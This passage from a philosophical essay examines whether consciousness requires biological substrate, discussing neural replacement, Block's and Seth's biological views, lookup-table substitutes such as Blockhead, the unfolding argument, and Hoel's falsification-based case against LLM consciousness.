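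The opponent still has trouble with the early stage, when the surgeons have replaced only the visual cortex. A patient who has lost the experience of red but none of the neurons for thinking presumably still believes that they see red, and is wrong. The opponent can accept that the patient is mistaken, or can say that the belief that one is seeing red consists partly of the experience, so nobody who lacks the experience can have quite that belief. On the second view, two patients whose thinking neurons are in exactly the same condition can have different beliefs.

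### Experience as a kind of neural activity

One explanation of why living neurons should matter is the identity theory, which holds that an experience is a certain kind of neural activity, in the way that water is H2O. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a clear liquid that fills the lakes and quenches thirst but has a different chemical make-up, which he called XYZ. This liquid does what water does, but it isn't water. Similarly, according to the identity theory, a silicon duplicate of someone in pain has a state that is caused by injury and leads to wincing and complaints, but that state isn't pain.

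If an experience is a certain brain activity, then a system without that activity lacks the experience. An identity theorist therefore does not need to find an extra ingredient that neurons supply and chips lack, just as a chemist does not need to find what turns H2O into water. Showing that the identity holds is difficult. In a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block said that a description of what happens in the brain during an experience might turn out to be the explanation people want. He also said that reaching an explanation would take a real breakthrough.

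Even if pain is shown to be a certain kind of neural activity, it follows only that a silicon system cannot be in pain. The system might still have some other experience that no human has. To show that silicon isomorphs have no experience at all, proponents of the biological view have to identify experience in general with something that silicon systems lack.

The theory also leaves open how much the material can vary. Block, following the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, notes that wood, metal and glass can all have the same temperature, because their molecules can have the same average kinetic energy. Experience might likewise be a physical property that several materials can share. Closer To Truth's *Block's Biological Reductionism* reports that Block offers one candidate for this property, the electrochemical nature of all known cases of consciousness. A theorist who picks too narrow a property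 risks being accused of chauvinism, the charge functionalists bring against anyone who denies minds to creatures just because they lack brains.

### Two claims about biology

People who say that consciousness needs biology may mean that biology adds something beyond function, so that experience might change even if a chip sent all of a neuron's signals. Or they may mean that only biology can perform the function, so that no chip could send all those signals. Either belief could lead someone to what Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* calls the biological requirement, that having experiences requires having biological states. But someone with the second belief can accept Chalmers's principle in full, because on that view silicon isomorphs of a brain are impossible.

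The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith is often listed with Searle and Block, but in the Institute of Art and Ideas' *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, he denies that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in whether they are conscious. Like the philosopher Rosa Cao, he argues instead that what a system is made of limits what it can do.

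The two claims are easy to confuse because people describe functions at different levels of detail. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel separates the view that computers cannot match the abilities of conscious animals from the view that they could match them and still lack consciousness. He thinks one might read Searle as holding the second view and Block as exploring both. But Schwitzgebel means only broad abilities, such as having a long-term memory or picking out the edges of objects. A computer with those abilities might still differ from a brain in its fine-grained organisation, and Chalmers's principle would then not apply to it.

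*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies fourteen objections to the idea that digital machines could be conscious, by subject and by strength. An objection may concern which outputs a machine can give for its inputs, the steps it takes to produce them, or the physical make-up that carries out those steps. A degree 1 objection counts against the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, but leaves open whether digital machines could be conscious. A degree 2 objection makes conscious digital machines unlikely in practice, and a degree 3 objection rules them out. The table gives some of the paper's examples, along with an objection about carbon that the paper mentions separately.

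| Objection | What it concerns | Degree of force |
|---|---|---|
| Human insight goes beyond what any algorithm can do | Inputs and outputs | 3 |
| Consciousness would take an impractical amount of computation | Inputs and outputs | 2 |
| Experience depends on physical time, which standard models of computation ignore | Steps | 1 |
| Consciousness needs analogue processing | Steps | 3 |
| Computation depends on what would have happened, consciousness only on what does happen | Physical make-up | 1 |
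| Only carbon has the right intrinsic nature | Physical make-up | 3 |

The objections about analogue processing and carbon both have the highest degree, although the first is about what digital machines can do and the second is about what they are made of. The degrees therefore do not distinguish between these two claims about biology.

The objection about carbon is the purest form of the claim that biology adds something beyond function. It implies that even a perfect silicon duplicate of a human being, which would breathe out silicon dioxide (sand) instead of carbon dioxide, would not be conscious. Campero and colleagues suspect that defenders of biology would more likely say that carbon is simply a better building material, because it forms stronger bonds and its oxides are gases. They also find Block's China example ambiguous, since it might show that no system built for computing can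 be conscious, or only that the spacing and timing of the computations matter.

Some recent work leaves little room for a material to contribute anything beyond its function. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) describe systems at five levels, from outward behaviour to the exchange between an organism and its environment. They treat dependence on a material as a limit on what can realise the functions at these levels. But they start by assuming that experience depends on a system's organisation, which someone who thinks material matters apart from anything it does would dispute.

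### Block on electrochemical signalling

Block returned to the subject in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, published online in 2025 and in print in 2026. He asks whether the computations that go with consciousness need a particular kind of realizer. His candidate is partly electrical, partly chemical signalling. A signal travels through a neuron electrically, the neuron releases chemicals at a synapse, and the next neuron turns the chemical signal back into an electrical one.

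Block told Carroll that this was just a speculation, and that he does not think the substrate is what counts. Neurons might work with different ions (electrically charged atoms), and perhaps there is even some way of doing it in silicon. Block accepted Carroll's comparison with an abacus, which adds numbers by a different process from an electronic computer. The difference in process might matter, but whether the abacus is iron or wood does not. This fits Block's verdict on the traveller made of tiny ships, whose synapses went on working in the same way.

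Some of Block's evidence comes from evolution. Comb jellies, which are soft-bodied sea animals, have an almost purely electrical nervous system during at least one stage of life. Research published in 2023 suggested that they, not sponges, were the first animals. Block points out that more complex animals, including humans, evolved from creatures with electrochemical nervous systems and not from comb jellies. He admits that newer findings may count against the 2023 results.

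Even if the history is right, it gives little support to the claim that biology adds something beyond function. Chemical synapses may have helped complex animals evolve by improving learning or control, but those are functions. Block considers both possibilities, according to the SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*. Chemical synapses let neurons inhibit one another, though some electrical synapses do this too, and learning in living brains requires chemical ones. If chemistry made better learning possible, then on this evidence a chip that learned equally well would have lost nothing.

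Block makes a more relevant comparison with freezing, which a computer can simulate without turning any liquid into a solid. Reasoning seems different, because a machine that goes through the steps of reasoning arguably does reason. Block told Carroll that nobody knows whether consciousness is more like freezing or reasoning. He thinks people can only judge other beings by their similarity to humans, and he sees no reason to favour similarity of computation over similarity of mechanism, so he gives each a probability of 50 per cent. Similarity of mechanism would favour consciousness in insects, while similarity of computation would favour it in AI systems. He would be more impressed by a machine that developed a first-person point of view without any first-person material in its training data, a condition that addresses the worry about imitation he raised in 1978.

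The implications of his candidate for neural replacement depend on which processes matter. In Chalmers's series, the first chips take in and give out the same chemical signals as the neurons they replace, so signalling between cells stays electrochemical until the surgeons connect neighbouring chips by digital links. If only the conversion between chemical and electrical signals matters, only the digital links would threaten experience. If processes inside the cell matter as well, the first chip would already threaten it.

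The blog SelfAwarePatterns sums up its author's reaction, and that of the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, as "Where's the mechanism?" Any realizer plays some lower-level causal role of its own, so the dispute may be about which layer of function is crucial. And if another realizer could have the same effects on the rest of the brain, it is hard to see what makes the biological one special. An identity theorist can reply that different events can have the same effect, as when a fall and a punch cause the same bruise, so an experience could have effects that something other than an experience might also have had. But this reply makes testing even harder, because the two hypotheses then predict the same behaviour.

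A keynote at ESPP (2026), a conference on philosophy and psychology, disputed how Block frames the choice. According to its abstract, roles and realizers are inseparable in living, conscious beings, so asking which of them determines consciousness is a mistake. This brings the biological view closer to the claim that only biology can perform the function.

### Seth on living systems

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He calls this biological naturalism, a name Searle had used for a somewhat different view. Seth does not tie consciousness to one material, because he thinks life need not be based on carbon.

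Seth starts from the theory that the brain perceives by predicting the causes of its sensory signals and correcting the predictions when they fail. Some of these predictions concern the body and mainly help keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth connects them with emotions and moods, which feel good or bad, and with the experience of being a self. He then argues that the work of staying alive extends down to individual cells. Every cell continually rebuilds its own parts and maintains its own boundary, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. Computers, like car factories, do not produce themselves.

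Seth connects the cell with the brain through the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how systems resist disorder. To stay alive, a system must keep its entropy, roughly its disorder, low. It cannot measure its entropy directly, but it can reduce free energy, a related quantity that sets an upper limit on entropy. Under certain assumptions, reducing free energy amounts to reducing errors in predicting sensory signals. Seth concludes that a cell's self-maintenance and a brain's perception may be forms of the same process, and that experience may depend on both.

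A machine could do much of what this account describes. For example, a robot could predict its battery level and temperature and act to keep them steady. Self-production sets living things apart, but the account does not show that experience needs it. Perception may have evolved to keep organisms alive, but that does not mean that only living things can perceive. Seth thinks that if nobody can clearly separate a brain's material from its activity, there is less reason to assume that the material does not matter. He does not claim to have ruled out conscious silicon.

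Self-production is also something a system does. A chip with the same input-output behavior as a neuron sends the right signals but does not rebuild itself, so if Seth is right, experience might be lost even though every signal stayed the same. That would contradict Chalmers's principle if each neuron counts as a single component, but not if the principle is applied in enough detail to include the cell's metabolism. Whether Seth's view gives biology a role beyond function therefore depends on how finely one describes the function.

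Seth repeats Block's 2019 charge that the replacement argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, it would change as the chips went in, whether or not the person noticed. The charge is fair against the short version that Seth gives, in which replacing one cell seems unlikely to make a difference, so replacing all of them should not either. Someone who thinks the material matters has no reason to grant the first step. Chalmers does not rely on that step, so an opponent still has to answer his argument, as Mogensen tries to do in defending the biological view. Seth also doubts that a perfect silicon neuron is possible, and thinks that if it is not, we can learn little from imagining one.

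Seth has since made his case to a wider audience in an essay, "The Mythology of Conscious AI", which won the 2025 Berggruen essay prize. Gardels (2026) states the essay's thesis in his title, *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) replies to this kind of view by granting that a simulated metabolism differs physically from a real one, but denying that this difference alone shows biology is necessary, because the simulation might perform a similar function. That is correct, but a similar function proves similar experience only if one already accepts functionalism. Ruffini, in *Computation & Consciousness*, replies to Seth and Godfrey-Smith that their case depends on an ambiguity in the word "computation". This objection bears on whether brains do something that computers cannot, but it does not address the claim that a computer could do everything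 a brain does and still lack experience.

One of Schwitzgebel's two objections to that claim comes from his work with Jeremy Pober on extraterrestrial life. Aliens with sophisticated behaviour have plausibly evolved in many different materials, and it would be strange luck if human beings were among the few that were conscious. This is a problem for anyone who thinks consciousness requires the exact chemistry of life on Earth. Seth and Block can allow for conscious aliens, since aliens would be alive and might have some form of electrochemical signalling. But if they accept that much variety, they need a reason to exclude computer chips.

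Schwitzgebel also objects that, on this view, consciousness would no longer be an important psychological property. Two systems could learn, talk and plan equally well, yet only one would be conscious. He thinks this is possible but that the burden of proof falls on whoever asserts it. An identity theorist can reply that experience plays an important role in human beings even if something else could play the same role in a machine, just as petrol moves one car and a battery moves another. This reply would be more persuasive if there were reason to think that electrochemical signalling or self-production is part of what experience is. So far the evidence fits equally well with the idea that these processes are just how human brains produce their signals and keep themselves running.

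## Replacing a whole region by something that works differently inside

Zuboff's gadget replaces a whole visual cortex, whereas each chip in Chalmers's series replaces a single neuron. No part of the gadget has to correspond to any individual neuron it replaced.

For example, suppose we replace B and C in the three-component system with a dial that has four positions, one for each combination of states that B and C could be in. The dial receives A's signal, can turn once per time step, and sends out a pulse whenever its position stands for C firing.

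| Dial position | B and C before | Output now | Next position if A is 0 | Next position if A is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The dial has the same boundary function as the pair it replaced. A has two states and the dial has four, so the whole system also still has eight states, with the same sixteen transitions between them. But those states no longer belong to three separate parts. Before the replacement, a surgeon could hold B silent while C went on changing. To get the same effect now, someone would have to push the dial back from position 4 to position 2 every time it got there. We can count positions 3 and 4 together as "B firing", but a group of positions is not a part of the dial, and Chalmers's definition of organisation requires parts.

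Other substitutes differ more from the original. If the system starts at 0 0 0, a dial with three positions would work just as well, because no transition leads to position 3. So would a device that stored every signal A had ever sent and looked up the correct output.

### What counts as a fine enough grain

In his 1995 paper, Chalmers requires only a grain fine enough to determine how a system is disposed to behave, and he allows that in the brain a level coarser than single neurons might be enough.

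This clause does not exclude the dial. Describing the small system as two components, A and a partner with four states, is enough to determine everything it will do, and both versions fit that description. A division into very few components can determine all of a system's behaviour if each component has enough states. We could even describe a brain as a single component with an astronomical number of states. The two hemispheres make up a very simple system only if we give each just a few states.

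Read literally, the 1995 clause would include a lookup table that replaces an entire brain, but Chalmers does not think such a table would be conscious. In his book he also requires the grain to determine judgements. This excludes the table only if a person's judgements depend on how the brain works inside, and not just on its outputs.

Chandaria and colleagues name three conditions under which computational functionalism, the view that computational roles determine mental states, supports substrate independence. The brain's dynamics must be computable, real hardware must be able to run the simulation, and the simulation must preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on. Even when a substitute for a region meets the first two conditions, people can still disagree about whether it meets the third. Some philosophers conclude from such substitutes that internal wiring never mattered,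 while others conclude that functionalism is false or that a substitute must reproduce the mechanism as well as the signals.

### Blockhead and Blocky

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that internal wiring does not matter. He starts with Blockhead, a being that Block described in 1981 and thought had the intelligence of a toaster. In Pelczar's version, surgeons remove a person's brain and connect the body by radio to a computer running an enormous Excel workbook. Each sheet has three columns. At every moment, the computer finds the current state of the sense organs in the first column, sends the muscles the instruction next to it in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. Changing sheets lets the body respond differently to the same input, which it must do to learn. With enough sheets, it would do whatever the person would have done.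 Pelczar grants that the workbook would need more resources than the universe contains.

Pelczar thinks Blockhead would have a mind just like the original person's. He bases this on a theory he calls perimetric functionalism. A brain's perimeter consists of the sensory neurons that take in signals from the body and the motor neurons that send signals out to it. Its perimetric properties are the states of these neurons, or of whatever replaces them, and how the outputs would respond to each possible input. Pelczar identifies beliefs, desires and intelligence with perimetric properties. He holds that experience follows from these properties by natural law but is not identical to them. Unlike a behaviourist, he can say that a completely paralysed person still has beliefs, because the brain would still send the same outputs if anything were there to receive them.

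Pelczar offers two arguments for the part of the theory about belief. The first is that our beliefs are whatever is primarily responsible for our behaving as believers do, and the brain's input-output properties are primarily responsible for that. The second is that natural selection favoured brains both for their cognitive abilities and for the behaviour they produced, so the abilities must be the properties that produce the behaviour. A critic can reply to both that the wiring is also responsible. When someone runs from a tiger, the motor neurons act last, but few people would say that the belief in the tiger is located there. Pelczar admits that neither argument settles this, and challenges his opponents to give a reason to think the wiring is necessary.

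The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that Blockhead is static, because someone has written down all its responses in advance and its earlier states do not shape its later ones in the right way. Pelczar answers that the earlier sheets do determine which sheet is open later. He also imagines that, before he was born, a demon wrote down every possible state of his brain in a notebook, and that the demon now puts his brain into the state the notebook prescribes at each moment. Pelczar thinks he would still have a mind. He is probably right, and the story is a good answer to the complaint about writing things down in advance. But the brain in the story still goes through all its usual neural states, and Blockhead has none.

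In another of Pelczar's cases, surgeons switch a circuit deep in the brain from the state that normally goes with believing something to the state that goes with denying it, and rewire it so that nothing else in the brain changes. Pelczar says the belief stays the same. He compares the circuit to a wooden rod that turns a magnet. Turning the rod has always produced an electrical field, but that does not mean it would do so with the magnet detached. This is a fair warning about evidence from ordinary brains, in which wiring and outputs always go together, but it applies equally to Pelczar, since the same evidence cannot show that the outputs are what matters. He adds that if the person did come to believe that something had changed, introspection might be misreading the detached circuit. On his own theory, however, the person could not come to believe this, because a belief about one's beliefs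 is also a perimetric property, and the perimeter has not changed.

Pelczar then extends his theory to experience by adapting Chalmers's dancing qualia argument. Blocky has an ordinary brain, except that a workbook replaces his visual cortex and sends the rest of his brain what the cortex would have sent. Someone flips a switch that exchanges the workbook for the visual cortex of a person whose brain is otherwise just like his. In outline, the argument is:

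1. Suppose that the laws of nature allow Blocky's visual experience to change when the switch flips.
2. The laws of nature do not allow his beliefs to change.
3. So he could wrongly believe that his visual experience had stayed the same.
4. But a sane and sober person could not be wrong about such a sudden and dramatic change.
5. So his visual experience cannot change.
6. After the switch, his brain is physically just like the other person's, so his experience must have been like that person's all along.
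7. The same holds for any two brains with the same perimetric properties, including an ordinary brain and Blockhead's.

Pelczar expects opponents to dispute his claims that Blocky's beliefs stay the same and that Blocky could not be mistaken about his experience. He complains that Chalmers makes a claim like the first in his own argument but hardly supports it, beyond saying that isomorphic brains leave no room for a difference in belief. Pelczar thinks his own theory of belief provides the missing support.

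The claim about Blocky's beliefs does not need that theory. Like Searle's patient early in the operation, he still has all the neurons he thinks with, and they work as before. The last step does need the theory, because Blockhead has no neurons outside the table. If we tried to reach Blockhead gradually, by adding tables for hearing and eventually for thinking, an opponent could again say that belief disappears along with experience. Pelczar's case for lookup tables is therefore much stronger for the visual cortex than for a whole brain.

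Even the weaker conclusion is awkward for Chalmers. His dancing qualia argument requires the backup circuit to send the right signals to the rest of the brain. He also stipulates that the circuit has the same internal organisation as the neurons, but this does not help explain why the subject notices nothing. If the argument works for his silicon circuit, it also seems to work for a lookup table in the visual cortex. Chalmers could reply that some of a person's judgements about colour take place in the visual cortex itself. He would then need to say which ones, and why losing them would not affect the rest of the brain.

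### Pruss's half-centimetre cube

Pruss (2014), in *The neural prosthetic argument against naturalism*, begins with a smaller region and concludes that functionalism is false. His first premise is that if a machine handles the signals at the faces of a cube of brain tissue half a centimetre across exactly as the tissue did, replacing the cube with the machine could leave the person's mental functioning unchanged. Functionalists can hardly reject this premise, because they rely on a stronger version of it when they argue that someone could replace the whole brain bit by bit. A brain of 1,250 cubic centimetres would take 10,000 such replacements.

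His second premise is that if functionalism is true, the realizers of basic mental states must be at least fairly natural. A natural property marks a real similarity between things, as having a certain mass does and being either a teapot or more than a mile from Leeds does not. Engineers could make the machine in the cube as messy as they liked without changing what happens at the cube's faces. If the cube was part of the realizer of a pain, the new realizer would be too messy to count as fairly natural, and functionalism would imply that the pain had gone. But by the first premise, the person's mental functioning could be just as it was. Pruss concludes that functionalism is false if both premises are true.

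Pruss then argues from this against naturalism, the view that the natural world includes everything there is to the mind. He thinks functionalism is the most plausible form of naturalism, and that its rivals would probably tie the mind to living tissue. But if replacing one cube could leave the mind intact, and the same would be true of each later cube, then a mind could survive the loss of all its living tissue, which would count against those rivals too. He suggests that gradual replacement may therefore favour dualism.

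The argument's weak point is its premise that realizers must be fairly natural. Functionalists need some limit on what can be a realizer, because otherwise we could group the molecular states of a rock so that they appear to follow any program. But they can set this limit by requiring the states to cause one another in the way the role specifies, for all possible inputs, and the messy machine meets that requirement. A heating system can keep a house at twenty degrees however tangled its pipes are, and a half-centimetre cube of cortex, with several million neurons and the vessels that feed them, is also fairly messy. The day before, Pruss had argued that functionalism requires basic mental states to be perfectly natural. He regards "fairly natural" as what remains even if his critic Brian Cutter is right, but this weaker requirement still needs its own argument.

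Functionalists who think that internal organisation matters can also reject his first premise. It applies to every machine with the right boundary function, including a lookup table that replaces millions of neurons, and Chalmers's principle does not cover such a table. Pelczar can accept the first premise and still avoid the conclusion. In his theory, the interior of the brain is not part of what realizes a belief, so it doesn't matter how messy the interior is.

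A commenter named William objected that brain tissue is always changing, so a machine that matched a cube today might not match what the cube would have become. Pruss answered that we can suppose the brain is deterministic. He could also have said that a machine whose behavior later differed from what the tissue's would have been never had the same boundary function.

### A relation that includes the mechanism

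Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, think that the mechanism has to be preserved. In earlier work they had defined a system's functional states entirely by its future outputs. Two states x and y count as the same if, for every possible sequence of inputs w, the system would give the same output after starting in x and receiving w as it would after starting in y. They write this as

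x ~ y if and only if b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every w.

If we merge all the reachable states of a system that count as the same, we get what mathematicians call a quotient. Any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same quotient. This definition is attractive because nobody has to decide what a system's states mean.

Starting from 0 0 0, the three-component system can reach six of its eight states. Two of these, 1 0 1 and 1 1 1, have the same output now and lead to the same next state whatever the input is, so the quotient merges them and has only five states. B is silent in the first and firing in the second, but this makes no difference at that moment because A is already enough to make C fire next. If B's firing contributed to the system's experience, the quotient would omit that contribution.

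A lookup table for this system might have a separate entry for every history of inputs. Merging the histories that lead to the same future behaviour leaves the same five states. By the same reasoning, a brain and a Blockhead with the same complete behaviour have the same quotient. Kanai and Ma accept that their earlier definition has this consequence, and now think the definition misses differences that are likely to matter for consciousness.

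They therefore extend the definition to include interventions inside the system, such as holding a component fixed, and readouts of its internal parts. Two states now count as the same only if every permitted combination of input, intervention and readout gives the same result for both. A readout of B is enough to distinguish 1 0 1 from 1 1 1.

One system realizes the organisation of another, in their sense, if the states, inputs, interventions and readouts of the two can be matched one to one so that corresponding changes always have corresponding effects. The match must also preserve the boundaries between the agent, its body and the world. The states must be real physical differences within the system that affect what it does next, which rules out a rock whose states exist only in a code someone uses to interpret it.

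Kanai and Ma test the relation on a system with two variables, x and y. At each step, x takes y's previous value, and y takes x's previous value, reversed if the input is 1. A machine with two memory registers and the same rules passes the test. They compare this machine with an unfolded circuit, in which signals only move forward and each variable has a new node for every time step. The circuit gives the same outputs up to some fixed number of steps, but no single part of it plays the role of y throughout. Holding y at 0 requires clamping one register in the machine but a whole row of nodes in the circuit, so the circuit fails the test. A lookup table also fails. The dial would fail as a substitute for B and C because no part of it can be held fixed in place of B.

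This determines what a substitute must preserve once someone has chosen which interventions and readouts to include. Kanai and Ma say that the system's own physical organisation should determine that choice, but a neuron's ion channels are as real as the neuron. A silicon chip fails the test if we include interventions on ion channels, and the dial passes if we leave out interventions on single neurons. Kanai and Ma leave open which level of detail is relevant to consciousness, so Seth could accept their whole framework and still insist on including interventions on a cell's metabolism. Their main result is also conditional. If experience depends only on this kind of organisation, any system with that organisation has the same experience, even if people call it a simulation.

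### The unfolding argument

Neuroscientists have used the unfolded circuit against theories that tie experience to the brain's wiring. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue mainly against recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory. According to the first, seeing becomes conscious when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. The second ties consciousness to a measure of how a system's parts affect one another. On both theories, a feedforward network, in which signals never loop back, is not conscious.

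The argument has four premises. The science of consciousness relies on people's reports and on measurements known to go with them. For any network with loops, there is a feedforward network with the same input-output function. No experiment can tell the two apart without looking inside. And researchers cannot treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the start, because they are trying to find out how the two are related. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are false if the feedforward twin is conscious, and untestable if their defenders insist that it is not.

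In one example, Doerig and colleagues imagine surgeons replacing the brain region that processes sound with a feedforward implant that takes in and sends out the same nerve signals. The patient still says that the rain sounds like music, and does as well as before in every experiment on hearing. Doerig and colleagues also show how an engineer could raise the score on the integration measure as far as they like without changing behaviour. The engineer adds a device with a very high score, then a second device that undoes the first one's effect on the signals.

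A feedforward network has no lasting memory, so a feedforward twin needs new layers for every additional moment. Suppose the three-component system starts at 0 0 0 and, from the second step on, receives a pulse at every other step. The output eventually comes on and stays on for as long as the pattern continues if there was also a pulse at the first step, and flickers if there was not. A circuit that keeps only the last thousand inputs will eventually be unable to distinguish these two cases. An implant that had to match a patient's hearing for life might need enough layers to cover a lifetime of input. Doerig and colleagues accept that feedforward networks usually need many more neurons, and suggest that this is why brains have loops, but the impracticality does not refute an argument about what is possible in principle.

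Defenders of integrated information theory have objected to the ban on using brain activity as evidence. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post, describes one published defence, according to which it is fair to use what we know about a human's internal structure when comparing the human with a black box. That seems reasonable, since every system whose reports we already trust has a brain. But loops and functions occur together in those brains, so success in predicting human reports does not show which of the two matters. The unfolding argument is convincing as a warning that such data cannot favour a wiring theory over a functional one, but the data cannot favour the functional theory either.

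In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (2022), Herzog, Schurger and Doerig reply to critics who appeal to experience itself. They argue that if a system's wiring determines its experience regardless of what it reports, we cannot trust reports about experience. Integrated information theory starts from axioms about what experience is like, and those axioms rest on such reports. A defender could answer that human reports are accurate because the right wiring and the right reports go together in human brains, but this would make their accuracy something of a coincidence.

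A feedforward substitute does not challenge every theory that mentions loops. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, points out that some researchers count recurrent processing theory as a computational theory, provided that "recurrent" describes the algorithm and not the wiring. Doerig and colleagues make a similar point about global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. They sketch a feedforward network that does this by copying the information from each layer to the next. But a lookup table could give the same outputs without making anything widely available, so other substitutes can still pose a problem for workspace theories.

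### Substitution and triviality

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, turn this into a general problem. To test a theory, researchers use data about the inside of a system to predict its experience, then compare that prediction with what they infer from the system's reports or behavior. Suppose a theory says that the three-component system hears a tone when, and only when, B fires, and researchers infer from the system's output that it hears one. If we put in the dial, the output and the inference stay the same, but the theory predicts that the system hears nothing, because there is no B to fire. The theory must be wrong about one of the two systems, unless the inference is wrong.

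Their first theorem is that if a theory's internal data can vary while the reports stay fixed, either every inference from reports is mistaken or the theory is already false. The theorem assumes only that the theory does not make the same prediction about everything. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, attribute the problem to the fact that the process a theory treats as the source of consciousness need not accompany any particular behaviour.

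Basing the predictions on the reports themselves would avoid the mismatch but create another problem. Kleiner and Hoel's second theorem shows that if the reports completely determine the data used for prediction, the theory is either already false or impossible to falsify by any conceivable experiment. For example, someone who holds that a system is conscious whenever it acts conscious can never find a system that acts conscious and is not.

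The first theorem refutes a theory only if we trust what the substitute reports. Chalmers and his critics disagree about whether we should, so the theorem cannot settle their dispute. Kleiner and Hoel object to relying on human reports alone, because this would make the behaviour of an octopus worthless as evidence, and because interventions such as magnetic stimulation might produce the same mismatches within human brains. But researchers can look beyond human reports without trusting every report, because Block's worry about systems designed to imitate people applies to an implant but not to an octopus.

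*No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) replies that a functionalist theory can give the same prediction before and after the substitution. When one computer simulates another, its states can stand in the same relations to one another as the original's, even if they are physically different and the simulation takes longer. Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, answers that a theory is trivial if its predictions always follow the reports. He also extends the argument from wiring to programs. Every computable function has a shortest program that computes it. A theory that makes different predictions for the original program and the shortest one creates a mismatch, because the reports are the same for both. If the theory makes the same prediction for every program that computes the function, its prediction depends only on the function, as the reports do.

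Hoel's dilemma divides the positions in this debate fairly neatly. Pelczar bases his predictions on input-output properties, which makes his theory trivial by Hoel's standard. Kanai and Ma allow internal mechanism to matter, so their approach is open to mismatches. Neither result shows that the theory is false, because a true theory might be untestable. Hoel assumes that some falsifiable and informative theory of consciousness is true, and acknowledges that his conclusion about consciousness itself depends on this assumption.

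*Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, by the blogger jackmastermind, attacks this assumption with a story about early chemists who agree to count anything that looks like water as water. Ethanol passes their test but is not H2O. The chemists should conclude that their test was too crude and keep the theory that water is H2O. Reports might similarly be a crude test for consciousness, good enough for finding it in people but not for recognising every substitute.

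Hoel applies his argument to large language models whose connections no longer change after training. In principle, engineers could convert such a model into a network with a single hidden layer, and then into a lookup table with the same outputs. He thinks that only a trivial theory could count the table as conscious, and that any property lost in the conversion would produce mismatches, so he concludes that the model is not conscious either. In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, julianrdcosta rejects the premise that the table is not conscious. In *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, jacktlab objects that the proof assumes that illusionism and interactionist dualism are false. Illusionism holds that consciousness as people usually conceive it is an illusion, and interactionist dualism holds that a non-physical mind affects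 the brain. Hoel answered in the comments on jacktlab's post that if consciousness is an illusion, language models are not conscious anyway.

Hoel thinks the same reasoning does not rule out consciousness in human beings, because they never stop learning. He calls a system static if the same input always produces the same output, leaving aside randomness and changes that the inputs did not cause. A static table cannot replace a brain that changes with every experience. He argues that a theory based on learning also avoids triviality, because a brain can learn something without immediately showing it in its behaviour.

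By this definition, though, a push-button light switch is not static, since the same push turns the light on and then off. Pelczar's workbook is not static either, because it opens another sheet after each input. Blockhead would show every outward sign of learning that a person does, and the only thing that changed inside it would be the number of the open sheet. Hoel proposes that consciousness requires learning but does not say that learning is enough, so he need not count the light switch or Blockhead as conscious. But a theory that excludes Blockhead has to specify which internal changes count as the right kind of learning. A substitute that behaved the same but changed differently inside would then produce the same mismatch as before.

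## Removing the parts that are not in use

The workbook that stands in for Blocky's visual cortex lists a response to every signal it might receive, but the computer looks up very few of them in any one minute. Suppose someone deletes every entry the computer won't look up in the next minute. Everything in that minute still happens as it would have, and it would be strange if Blocky's experience changed. Yet the workbook no longer has the boundary function of a visual cortex, because it has no response to most of the signals it could have received.

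Several philosophers have used cases of this kind to argue against functionalism. They reason that a part that does nothing during an experience is irrelevant to it. But removing the part changes the system's functional organisation, so they conclude that the experience cannot depend on that organisation.

If the three-component system starts at 0 0 0 and receives a pulse at every step, A fires first, then A and C, then all three at every later step. This run uses only four of the sixteen transitions, so the other twelve could be removed without changing it.

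| Present state (A B C) | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 1 1 |

If we delete the other twelve, the system still goes through the same states and gives the same outputs. But its organisation has changed, because the old rules also determined what would happen if a pulse failed to arrive.

One such deletion is plugging the drain of a water tank that does B's job. The drain opens when the signals from A and C stop arriving together. In this run the tank is empty until it fills, and then it stays full, so no water leaves through the drain. A surgeon could plug the drain beforehand without affecting the run. If the input later stopped, the plugged tank would keep C firing for ever, whereas with a working drain the system would stop firing after three steps.

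None of this contradicts Chalmers's principle that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences, because the principle allows systems with different organisations to have the same experiences too. Plugging the drain is a problem for anyone who thinks that a particular experience requires a particular functional role, which follows if the experience is that role. It becomes a problem for Chalmers when the deletions continue until hardly any organisation is left.

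### Maudlin's Olympia

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) asks how little a machine could do while running a program that is supposed to produce experience. He starts with a clockwork machine called Klara, whose memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Klara reads, fills and empties the troughs according to its program. Suppose that one run of the program gives Klara a toothache.

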